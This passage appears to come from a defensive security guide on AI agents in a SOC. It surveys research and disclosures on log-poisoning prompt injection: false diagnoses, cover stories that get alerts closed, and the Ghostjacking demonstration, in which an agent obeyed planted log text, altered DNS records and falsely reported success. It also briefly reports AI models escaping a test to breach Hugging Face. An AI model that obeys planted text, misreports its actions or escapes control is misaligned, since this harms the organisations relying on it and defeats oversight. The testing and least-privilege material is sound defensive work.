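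The experiment covered all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, with five trials of each. In about 90% of the 180 trials, the agent's answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against the newer GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. The agents also added accurate details, such as the installed version of the web server, which would make the false diagnosis harder for a human reviewer to spot.

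For comparison, the researchers took ten standard prompt injections, which openly try to override the model's instructions. They ran each one three times on the social network with GPT-4o, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. False diagnoses succeeded 97% of the time on the same application, so a SOC that tested only the standard injections would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

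Detection software did little better. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, which look for injected instructions, missed every false diagnosis, and an academic detector called DataSentinel caught 15%. False diagnoses are hard to detect this way because they don't look like instructions.

These agents were repairing software, not investigating intrusions. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI tools in SOCs too, because those tools read similar data in a similar way, but they leave testing this to future research.

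### Replacing the untrusted fields

The same researchers built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before it reaches the model. Before deployment, the defender sends a unique, harmless string through every input they can find and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field that contains the string.

A language model then writes a template for each affected type of log entry that separates the untrusted field from the parts the application generates. The software tests each template on several random strings and has the model try again if the template fails. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

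When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each entry to a template and replaces the untrusted value with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused forty errors. People can read the original logs. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded.

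AIOpsShield's protection depends on how thoroughly the defender set it up. If the defender overlooks an input, or a software update introduces a new kind of log entry, text from that source reaches the model unchanged. Some entries also have no regular structure for a template to match. The researchers recommend that a person check the templates, because the automatic process can't guarantee that they are correct. AIOpsShield also doesn't cover text that arrives by other routes, such as from a malicious program among the agent's own tools.

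The researchers looked for inputs on each application's public interface, but an intruder on a clerk's laptop can choose file names and commands that nobody could set from outside. A SOC would therefore have to send test strings from a laptop too. Replacing attackers' words also doesn't protect against false evidence that needs no text, such as a theft disguised as a scheduled backup.

Removing text can also remove evidence. In a small test without attacks, an agent completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, which suggests little harm. But the faults in that test were mistakes such as a wrong port number, and outsiders' text rarely helps diagnose those. In security work, the untrusted field may contain the main sign of an attack, as when someone types database commands into a web form. If a label replaces the commands, the model can't recognise them. A system could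 run ordinary detection rules on the original field and give the model the result along with the label, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Results on newer models

The model Pandey and Bhujang used and the two Pasquini used are old by 2026 standards. Newer models resist crude instructions much better but can still be influenced, mostly by text that sounds like a reasonable explanation.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted instructions in cloud logs and gave them to eight models that could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The test software recorded the commands without running them. Each model was tested on 32 texts, five times each, for a total of 160 trials. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

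Shah also ran the texts through commercial filters. Microsoft's filter flagged 1 of the 32 and Google's flagged none, although both caught the same texts when they weren't in a log entry. The surrounding timestamps and service names apparently made the instructions look like normal operations. Testers therefore have to send their text through the real logging path, because pasting it into a chat window could give a falsely reassuring result.

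Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested the task closest to that of Tarnbrook's tool. He built a simulated company network and had two Google models decide whether to close alerts. Fixed instructions planted in the logs caused the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close one case but had no effect on Gemini 4.

He then used another AI model as the attacker. It wrote text for fields that an attacker could control, checked whether the alert was closed, and tried again. Against flash-lite, it got 22% of the remaining attacks closed on the first try and 56% within eight tries. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% closed on the first try, and the total was still 17% after four. The successful texts were cover stories that made the activity sound authorised or routine. When a fixed policy allowed the model being tested to close only lower-risk alerts, and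 only with high confidence, the totals fell to 30% for flash-lite and 8% for Gemini 4.

The percentages exclude attacks that the models closed without any planted text, which were 19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4. Cover stories raised the total number of attacks Gemini 4 closed from 4 to 8. These are small numbers from one researcher's simulation, and a real attacker may not learn whether the SOC closed an alert. Still, they show that a 2026 model can resist every fixed instruction in a test and still accept a convincing cover story.

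Malware analysis shows the same contrast. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) added false product descriptions to malicious files and asked models to judge them. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict to benign for 30 of the 35 files it had called malicious, but direct instructions changed none. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant. They often kept their verdict but lowered the severity or their stated confidence, which could still push a file down an analyst's queue. Prompting the model to verify claims roughly halved the number of benign verdicts.

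Outsiders can also forge details that models trust, such as the name of a message's author. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports that against defended agents, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while forged details succeeded in up to 50%. These were general-purpose agents, so the percentages may not carry over to security tools, but defences that separate instructions from data don't ensure that the data itself is genuine.

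### Disclosures about real products

The clearest case in a released product involves Gemini Cloud Assist, which answers questions about a customer's Google Cloud systems and summarises their logs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how researchers at the security company planted text in the browser-name field of a web request. When a user asked the assistant to explain the resulting log entry, the summary included a link the attacker had chosen.

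The sender didn't need an account on the victim's system. According to Tenable's longer report, *The Trifecta*, the planted text was hidden unless the user expanded the details of the prompt. A general question about recent errors could lead the assistant to the planted entry, even if the user hadn't selected it. Tenable warned that an attacker might also have made the assistant look up the customer's cloud resources and put the results in a link, but it did not demonstrate this.

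Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had been fixed. The fix made links in log summaries unclickable. That closes one way to exploit a manipulated summary but doesn't prevent outsiders' text from influencing the summary. A customer who retested the product only by looking for clickable links would learn very little about the original weakness.

Other disclosures show how common this delivery route is. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, reports that OpenClaw, an assistant that can control a user's computer and online accounts, copied text from outsiders' connection requests directly into its logs. His team confirmed that nearly 15 kilobytes, or several pages of text, could get through. A practitioner at LevelBlue, a security services company, used a web request to plant text intended to make a SOC chatbot report the wrong source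 address.

None of the studies above ran its attacks on a commercial AI security tool, so a buyer can't learn a product's failure rate from them. A vendor's statement that its product uses a recent model doesn't replace a test.

### Tracing harmless markers

A SOC can begin as the AIOpsShield setup does, by sending markers that contain no instructions. A marker is a unique string, such as a random serial number. The tester sends a different marker through each field in the table of log sources, so a marker found later can be traced to the field it came through.

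The tester then searches for each marker in three places: the SIEM, the input sent to the model, and the tool's output. The search should allow for changes in capitalization, shortened text and common encodings. If a marker appears in the SIEM but not in the model's input, a filter may have removed it, or the tool may not have opened that log during the test. If the tool's vendor won't let customers see the model's input, the tester has to rely on the output, where a missing marker is much weaker evidence that it never reached the model.

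Some markers have to start inside the organisation. At Tarnbrook, the tester would create a file with a marked name on a spare laptop and try to sign in with a marked username that doesn't exist. The tester would also send a marked email and, if the tool reads support tickets, open a marked ticket. If a guardrail proxy sits between the telemetry and the model, as in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the markers should go through it too.

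After finding routes to the model, the tester checks whether text on those routes can influence it. The tester prepares realistic events and adds a false but harmless claim to some of them. The SOC agrees in advance how each event should be handled. The claims should cover at least false authority, forged structure, cover stories and false diagnoses. Each can include an invented reference number to make it easy to find in the output. A small part of the test should use plain instructions for comparison.

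Tarnbrook's tool can run scripts and disable accounts, so the tester withholds its live permissions and connects it to stand-ins that record each request and return a believable reply without changing anything. Shah used this method and stopped each trial at the first dangerous command, because the stand-in's reply could have influenced what the model did next.

Every event with a planted claim needs a matching event without one, to show whether the claim changed the tool's behaviour. In Shah's results, Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 15.6% of trials with planted text and 18% of trials with harmless logs. Its behaviour was risky, but these figures give no evidence that the planted text made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs but did so in 19.4% of trials with planted text, so the text probably did affect it.

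### Scoring belief and action separately

Belief here means the conclusion in the tool's output, and action means any change it requests. Sonnet 4.6's results show why the two need separate scores. The model detected the planted text in 71.9% of trials and never issued the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it issued a different dangerous command while investigating or repairing. A test that measured only detection, or only obedience to the planted command, would have missed those other commands.

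| | No unjustified change requested | Unjustified change requested |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct conclusion** | Pass | The tool noticed the attack but still did something harmful |
| **False claim accepted** | An analyst may receive a wrong summary or rating | The planted text influenced both the conclusion and the response |

Closing an alert counts as an action here too, so Tarnbrook's tool fails on both scores if it accepts a cover story and closes the alert.

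Scoring whether the tool treated the planted claim as true also takes more than a yes or no. The scorer should record whether the tool lowered the severity, expressed less confidence or left out evidence that it reported for the matching event. The invented reference number appearing in a summary doesn't prove a failure, because a good summary might quote the planted text as suspicious, so somebody has to decide whether the tool treated the claim as true.

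A second language model can do some of that scoring, as one did for Pasquini and colleagues. They checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small doesn't rule out an error rate of several per cent. A SOC that scores automatically should have a person read a random sample of the trials, plus every trial in which the tool requested an unexpected action.

Fixed test texts become less informative once somebody has adjusted the defences to pass them. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a filter for forged notes in an agent's memory that looked effective until the researchers gave another model the filter's list of warning signs and had it rewrite the notes. The rewritten notes succeeded as often as they did with no filter. The SOC should therefore include a round in which the tester sees each result and revises the text, up to a number of attempts set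 beforehand.

The whole test needs repeating after any change to the model, its instructions, the log sources or the filters. Pandey and Bhujang give the same advice for new models and prompts, and their work illustrates how results go out of date. A simulated analyst they built from earlier research predicted that plain orders would hide 92% of malicious logs from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero.

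An update can also make a tool miss more attacks. Canale gave a small triage model a further round of training that rewarded correct verdicts. The model wrongly closed 36% of attacks of unfamiliar kinds before this training and between 43% and 86% after it, in all six runs. A vendor may replace the model behind a hosted tool without the customer changing anything, so Tarnbrook would need regular tests as well as notice of updates.

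### How much a clean test proves

A tool that passes every trial could still have a failure rate above zero, because a short test can miss occasional failures by chance. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The bound is about 5% for 60 trials and 1% for 300.

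| Trials with no failures | Upper 95% bound | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | Attacks that Canale's adaptive attacker tried to hide from a complete system |
| About 30 | About 10% | Pasquini and colleagues' standard injections |
| 60 | 4.9% | A small test at Tarnbrook |
| 160 | 1.9% | Shah's trials of Sonnet 4.6, counting only planted commands |
| 300 | 1.0% | A larger test at Tarnbrook |

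Published bounds are sometimes a little higher because researchers often use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the top and bottom of the range. Shah gives 2.3% for his 160 trials, and *Proof-of-Execution Memory* gives 1.3% for 300 trials in which a different defence had no failures.

A bound of 5% offers less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. At 1%, it would take about 69. An attacker can easily send 69 web requests, although they might trigger other alerts.

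The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the attacks the SOC is worried about. Sixty repeats of one sentence mostly measure how consistently the model handles that sentence. Tarnbrook could instead combine the five log sources in the table with four kinds of text and three events, which gives 60 different trials. If all of them passed, the 5% bound would apply to that mixture as a whole. But each log source would have had only 12 trials, so the bound for any one source would be 22%. To lower each source's bound to 5%, Tarnbrook would need 60 trials per source, or 300 in total.

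Testers have to set the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the results look good produces a misleading bound. One failure in 60 trials raises the bound to 7.7%, but the failure matters more than the percentage because it gives the SOC a working example to investigate. After a fix, testers restart the count from zero.

Running more trials doesn't reveal a kind of attack that the tester left out. Pasquini and colleagues' standard injections would support an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate, yet false diagnoses succeeded 97% of the time on the same application. Running 300 standard injections might have lowered the bound to 1% without revealing the problem. Tarnbrook's record of a clean test should therefore list the model version, the log sources and the kinds of text tried alongside the percentage, and give separate bounds for belief and action.

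## Tracing how an intruder could move through the tool unnoticed

The inventory shows what the tool can change, and the marker tests show where outsiders' text reaches the model. A defender can use both to draw an attack path, the steps an intruder could take from a first foothold, through the tool, to other machines and accounts.

### Drawing the path

In the drawing, each circle is something an intruder could read or control, such as a laptop, mailbox, account or server, and each arrow is a step from one circle to another. The defender starts with a likely foothold at one end and whatever the organisation most needs to protect at the other, then adds arrows until the two ends connect. The defender uses the marker tests to draw the arrows into the tool and the inventory to draw the arrows out of it.

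The defender labels each arrow with the permission the step needs, the trace it leaves and a control that would block the step. Noting who holds the permission helps, because different administrators usually manage the clerk's rights and the tool's. The defender also records which system stores the trace and whether the tool's account could alter it.

Many steps also help the intruder only if the result gets back to them. For example, if a misled tool resets an administrator's password, the new password has to appear somewhere the intruder can read it, such as a support ticket visible to the clerk. If no such place exists, the arrow doesn't belong in the drawing. Other steps, such as closing an alert or disabling an analyst's account, help the intruder immediately and need no return route.

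Counting the paths an intruder could take shows which controls cover only one way in. At Tarnbrook, an intruder can plant text in five kinds of log source, and six of the tool's ten permissions let it change something, which makes 30 paths. A stolen token adds another six, for a total of 36. Filtering all five log sources perfectly would still leave the six token paths, since someone with the token doesn't need to plant any text. Withdrawing all six permissions would leave no paths, but the tool could then only read. The count gives every path equal weight, but those that use scripts or credential resets are more dangerous because these can replace most of the other permissions.

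### The path at Tarnbrook

Suppose the clerk opens the attachment and an intruder takes control of the laptop. The EDR software raises an alert, which goes to the AI tool. The table shows one path the intruder could take from there.

| Step | Permission it needs | Trace it leaves | Control that would break the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The intruder runs a program on the laptop | The clerk's own rights | An EDR record and an alert | Ordinary protection on laptops |
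| 2. A false explanation enters the log | The clerk's own rights | The text itself, in the SIEM | Replacing untrusted fields before the model reads them |
| 3. The tool reads the explanation and accepts it | The tool's right to read alerts and logs | The model's input and conclusion, if Tarnbrook keeps them | Giving the part that reads logs no power to act |
| 4. The tool closes the alert | The tool's right to close alerts | An entry in the alert's history | Letting the tool recommend closure but not carry it out |
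| 5. The tool runs a harmful script on a server | The tool's right to run scripts | The EDR system's action log and the server's own records | Barring the tool from running scripts on servers |
| 6. The intruder uses a credential saved on that server | The rights of the account it opens | A sign-in from an unfamiliar machine | A second sign-in check |
| 7. The intruder weakens a detection rule | An administrator's rights | The rule's change history | Requiring a second person to approve rule changes |

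The intruder gains the most access at step 5. Until then, they control one laptop and have one clerk's rights, but the script gives them control of a server. The saved credential still has to get from the server to the intruder, so blocking servers from opening connections to unknown outside addresses could stop the attack even if the model is completely fooled.

After step 6, the intruder no longer needs the tool. Switching the tool off would stop further misuse of its permissions but wouldn't lock the intruder out of the administrator's account. If Tarnbrook discovers the harmful script, it has to treat all credentials saved on that server as stolen and replace them.

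Every step in the table leaves a trace, so the intruder goes unnoticed only if nobody checks the traces or somebody removes them. An intruder could remove them at Tarnbrook because the tool can run scripts on the servers that run the security systems, including the one that stores the SIEM's records. A trace on those servers is of little use unless there is a copy somewhere the tool can't reach.

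Controls at steps 3, 4 and 5 protect Tarnbrook even when a filter misses the planted text. *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), from the advisory company IANS, recommends controls of this kind. Each agent that takes in logs and alerts would have read-only access and its own identity with least privilege, and a person would have to approve high-impact actions.

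### Stolen tokens and flaws in the agent's software

An intruder who has the tool's token can skip steps 2 and 3, so filtering log fields doesn't help. A request made with a stolen token may come from an unfamiliar address and won't match any case the tool has opened, whereas a misled tool makes requests from its usual server while working on an open case. The defender can break this path by having the other systems accept the token only from the tool's server, and by issuing tokens that expire quickly.

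Intruders can also exploit flaws in the software around the model. An AI security tool includes ordinary programs that pass requests to the model, connect to other systems and store results, and these programs have bugs. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours and went after its databases. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application use models from different companies. Sophos gives the attack as an example of the shrinking time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. A SOC that updates its agent software once a week would often be too late to prevent such an attack.

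The drawing needs a separate circle for each such gateway and for the vendor of any hosted tool. If the vendor keeps a token for each customer, an intruder who breaks into the vendor can reach Tarnbrook's systems without going through a Tarnbrook laptop.

### Why the activity may not stand out

When an intruder misdirects the tool, its calls still come from an account that the security operations center (SOC) expects to see, and the receiving system records only that account, not who prompted the calls. Cohesity, a data protection vendor, warns that misdirected calls appear in logs as normal agent activity. It also warns that they generate no security alert, which is true if the SOC trusts the account enough to exempt it from alert rules, but not always, because a SOC can write such rules for the tool's account.

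An intruder who misleads the tool into making a harmful request is harder to detect than one who steals its token. A person's account may sign in from home, a hotel or a new phone, but a service identity normally connects from the same few servers, so a connection from elsewhere should be easy to spot. When the tool itself makes the harmful request, the request comes from its usual network address, so the address doesn't reveal the intrusion.

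The intruder's activity also resembles normal response work. MITRE's *Software Deployment Tools* (2017), an entry in its public catalogue of attackers' methods, suggests how to detect misuse of the programs that administrators use to install software across a company. Several of its suggestions, such as looking for scripts that run outside maintenance windows or come from an unusual console, rely on administrators following a routine. A security tool has to respond to attacks whenever they happen, so it may have good reason to run a script on any server at any hour. Tarnbrook would therefore have to check whether the script fits the alert that supposedly justified it.

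Finally, the tool can remove the warnings. At Tarnbrook, one wrongful closure would raise the day's total from 900 to 901, a change nobody would see in a chart. An exception, which makes a detection rule ignore certain activity, wouldn't add to the total.

The first two reasons apply to many trusted programs. A backup system has a familiar account and copies large amounts of data at night, so an intruder could also use it to go unnoticed. But a backup system can't normally close an alert about its own behaviour.

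### Intrusions through management software

Intruders have misused trusted management software for years, and the MITRE entry lists nine examples. The closest to Tarnbrook's case involves McAfee ePO, a console administrators use to control security software on many machines. The group APT32 took over a victim's console and used it to send out malware as if it were a normal software installation. Threat Group-1314 also moved between machines through a victim's endpoint management platform, Altiris.

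Some intruders needed only a tool's built-in features. VOID MANTICORE used a privileged account in Microsoft Intune, a service for managing company devices, to issue the command that wipes them. Administrators have that command so they can erase a lost laptop, much as a SOC can isolate an infected one. An intruder could do similar damage to Tarnbrook's business by using the AI tool's permission to isolate 2,300 machines, although reconnecting a machine is much easier than restoring a wiped one.

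The evidence is less certain for Wiper, a destructive program that MITRE says only "is believed" to have spread through an antivirus product's update system. Some of the other examples may not involve software the victim already used, since intruders can also bring a commercial remote-control program with them. The entry describes what the groups did but not how their victims found out, so it doesn't show how long such misuse usually goes unnoticed.

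MITRE notes that an intruder may need only an account on the management system in one place, but an administrator's account in another. It advises organisations to limit access to a few administrators, use credentials that work nowhere else, and make sure any account a supplier uses can be traced to that supplier. If the system can be set to install only digitally signed software, organisations should keep the signing certificates elsewhere, so that an intruder who takes over the system can't also approve malware.

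*EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, 2025) showed that intruders could also repurpose EDR software for attacks, and that defenders could detect and mitigate this.

### Keys stolen from suppliers

BeyondTrust sells software that support staff use to control other people's computers remotely. In 2024, an intruder stole a key from the company and used it to reach the US Treasury. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) describes what BeyondTrust's investigation found. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to get into a system in BeyondTrust's cloud account. There, the intruder obtained an infrastructure key that worked in a separate cloud account, and used it to reset local passwords in the remote support service. WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government, adds that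 the incident involved 17 customers.

The intruder reached some Treasury employees' workstations and unclassified documents, according to a Treasury letter quoted by The Stack. BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on December 2, 2024. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that BeyondTrust identified the stolen key on December 5 and revoked it promptly, but that the Treasury didn't hear about it until December 8.

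The key was powerful because it could reset passwords, which Tarnbrook's tool can also do. A customer can include a supplier in its map of attack paths but can't see the paths inside the supplier's systems. The Treasury had no way of knowing that a flaw in a third company's application led, through two of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts, to the Treasury's workstations.

The following year, intruders used tokens stolen from Salesloft, the company behind the sales chatbot Drift. Customers had connected Drift to other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. The thefts from Salesforce began around August 8, so the tokens still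 worked more than five weeks after June ended.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder exported customer accounts, user lists and support cases, then searched that data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. CyberScoop reported that Google, where the researchers work, knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. These thefts support the earlier warning that read access can be enough for an intruder.

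The intruder also used the tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The tokens gave access only to mailboxes that their owners or administrators had specifically connected to Drift, not to others in the same company. Tarnbrook's tool can read every mailbox, so an intruder who stole its token could read them all.

Salesloft announced on August 20 that it had detected a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft didn't say in that notice that anyone had stolen tokens. Google warned the public on August 26, and two days later it widened its advice from the Salesforce connection to every token stored in Drift or connected to it. A customer with a complete list of Drift's connections could have acted on that advice at once, but others first had to find out what they had connected.

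The intruder deleted the search jobs used in the theft, but this didn't affect the logs. Larsen and colleagues therefore told customers to check Salesforce's logs for the account that Drift used, and supplied a list of suspicious network addresses. Many belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A sales chatbot has no obvious reason to connect through Tor, so anyone who checked the addresses could have noticed the activity, even though it came from a trusted account.

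### Scanners that delivered malware

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that searches software for known weaknesses. Developers often set it to run whenever they build a new version of their software, in an environment that may also hold passwords and cloud keys. In March 2026, an intruder altered Trivy so that it stole those secrets.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated build system and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed that incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials but missed some. Microsoft (2026) likewise says the attackers used access left over from an earlier incident that hadn't been fully cleaned up.

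On March 19, the intruder used a service account called aqua-bot to publish a malicious release. The intruder also changed nearly all the version labels of a related component, so that customers who asked for a familiar version received the altered one. The altered component ran the malicious code first and then the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected and had no reason to suspect anything.

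The Trivy team identified the attack about three hours after it began. Even so, Aqua Security advises anyone who used the altered component at any time in a nearly 12-hour period to treat their secrets as exposed. On March 22, the team found that the intruder had regained access and was publishing more malicious files. Aqua Security also reports that Wiz found that a component of KICS, another security scanner, had been compromised in parallel.

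The European Commission used Trivy and received the malicious version through its normal updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that this was how an intruder got a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on March 19. That day, the intruder used the key to look for more secrets and created a new key under an existing user's account.

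The intruder took data belonging to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service. The stolen key had management rights that could have opened other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU had found no sign that the intruder used them. A defender has to record both the accounts an intruder could have reached and the data known to have been taken, because investigating staff must examine every account within reach before they can rule it out.

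On March 24, five days after the key was stolen, the Commission's SOC received alerts about possible misuse of Amazon's interfaces, a possible account takeover and an unusual amount of network traffic. None of these alerts depended on Trivy, which could have kept producing normal scan results while the intruder stole the data. The next day, the Commission secured the stolen key and disabled the new keys.

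The best-known attack of this kind came in 2020, when intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software and used it to enter US government agencies and large companies. FireEye, a security company, discovered the attack while investigating a breach of its own systems.

### No confirmed case through an AI security tool

A brief search found no confirmed intrusion through an AI security tool. The closest evidence comes from Tenet Security, which demonstrated an attack it calls Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet is a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

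In the main demonstration, Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocked a malicious request and logged its text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, an AI agent then read the log because an analyst had asked it to review blocked requests. The agent followed the instructions planted in the text and changed the company's domain name records, which direct browsers and mail systems, to point to the attacker. It then reported that it had resolved the problem. The attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

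This covers the middle of Tarnbrook's path. An outsider's text entered through a security log, the agent made a harmful change with permissions it already had, and the analyst received a reassuring report. In a demonstration with Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, the attack also passed from one AI to another. Sentry's own AI read a fake error report and recommended the attacker's fix, and a programming agent trusted the recommendation and ran the malicious code. If Tarnbrook's tool passed its conclusions to another agent, the drawing would need an arrow between them, because the second agent might accept a claim from the first that it would have questioned in a log.

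Infosecurity Magazine also repeats Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. It reports that 42% of those companies run Cloudflare and 48% run Datadog, another product in the demonstrations. A company running either product is vulnerable only if it has also connected an agent that reads the logs and can make changes, and the figures don't show how many have done so. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, by another vendor, PointGuard AI, says that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests, that nobody had confirmed one against a real company, and that the success rate shouldn't be applied to every model or deployment.

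The evidence for Tarnbrook's path is therefore strong in some places and missing in others.

| Part of the path | Kind of evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder spreads through security or management software | Observed in real intrusions | McAfee ePO, Altiris |
| A stolen key or token opens customers' systems | Observed in real intrusions | BeyondTrust, Drift |
| Text in a security log leads an agent to make a harmful change | Shown in a laboratory | Ghostjacking |
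| Planted text makes a model close an alert about a real attack | Shown in a simulation | Canale's experiment, described earlier |
| One intruder completes the whole path through an AI security tool | Inferred | The parts above |

Two recent incidents involved AI but provide little evidence about whether an intruder can turn a company's own AI security tool against it. Drift was an AI chatbot, but the intruder used its stolen tokens and had no need to mislead its model. In the other incident, in July 2026, the intruder was an AI system that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kohgadai (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach*, recounts how OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models, which had escaped from a test.

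The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring. Tools with permission to act are fairly new, so intruders have had little time to misuse them, and an investigator could easily mistake such an intrusion for a software error. To show that an intruder had caused Tarnbrook's tool to run a script, the investigator would need the text the model read just before it made the request, and Tarnbrook would have that text only if someone had decided to keep it.

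## Cutting the tool's permissions to what each task needs

An intruder who misleads Tarnbrook's tool, or steals its token, can run code on any of 2,300 machines. Filters and newer models make the first of these less likely, but they don't reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. To do that, the administrator has to cut the tool's permissions, which takes six steps:

1. Separate the part of the tool that reads untrusted data from the part that acts.
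2. Give each part its own identity.
3. Narrow what each identity covers.
4. Replace long-lived credentials with short-lived ones.
5. Withdraw rights over roles, logs and detection rules.
6. Cap the rate of actions.

The first step is to separate the program that reads the logs from the program that acts on them, because the other steps depend on that. If one program does both, its account needs the permissions for both jobs.

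### Separating reading from acting

After the change, Tarnbrook's tool has two parts. The reader is a language model that reads alerts and logs but can't change anything. The actor is ordinary software that makes changes and never receives the logs. The reader sends the actor a short form containing an alert number and a recommended action from a list. The form has no free-text field, so a sentence planted in a log can't reach the actor.

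Some tasks also need a model to plan several steps. For these, CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts particular values, such as the name of a machine. An ordinary program then carries out the plan. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against fixed rules before each call to another system.

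The labels are necessary because separation stops planted text from changing the plan, but not from changing a value that the plan uses. Suppose an analyst asks the tool to isolate whichever laptop an email describes as infected. An intruder who wrote the email could name the finance director's laptop. Tarnbrook avoids this by leaving the machine's name off the form. The actor looks up the alert number in the EDR system and isolates the machine that raised the alert.

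Attacks can get through at the handover between the two parts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. Very few attacks succeeded, and the paper traces all of them to the boundaries between agents, where untrusted data lost its label. No attack succeeded once data kept its label across those boundaries. A SOC would make the same mistake if it trusted the reader's conclusions just because they came from its own software.

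Permissions divided between two programs also may not stay divided. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by several agents in a company can combine. At Tarnbrook, for example, the reader might have permission to write support tickets, and another agent might carry out password resets requested in tickets. The administrator therefore has to follow the indirect steps from the inventory for all the agents together.

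### Two identities and what each covers

The reader's identity needs to read alerts, logs and the staff directory. It doesn't need every log source, so the administrator leaves out payroll logs. Staff can forward suspicious messages to one dedicated mailbox, which is the only mailbox the reader can access.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting how much data a request returns, as well as which requests an agent can make. For Tarnbrook's reader, this could mean capping each search at a few hundred log lines and masking anything that looks like a password or token. Masking will miss some secrets, so read access remains a risk.

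The actor's identity needs one permission, to isolate laptops. Its scope excludes servers and the security team's own laptops, because an intruder could isolate those laptops to cut off the people who would respond. Some EDR products may not offer a permission this narrow, in which case Tarnbrook can put a small gateway program between the actor and the EDR system. The gateway holds the EDR credential and accepts only requests to isolate eligible laptops. That credential gives it broader permissions than the actor has, so it belongs on a separate, well-protected server.

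The gateway or the EDR system has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no enforced control behind them.

Choosing which functions to offer the model isn't enough either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they limited which functions an agent had but didn't, by default, check whether each call was authorised. A model with an "isolate machine" function could therefore isolate any machine the account covers.

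Models also don't reliably choose the least powerful tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents tested chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

### Credentials that expire

The sooner a token expires, the less time an intruder has to use a stolen copy. The tokens stolen from Salesloft still gave access to customers' systems more than five weeks later. If Tarnbrook's tokens lasted 15 minutes, a copied one would expire before most thieves tried it.

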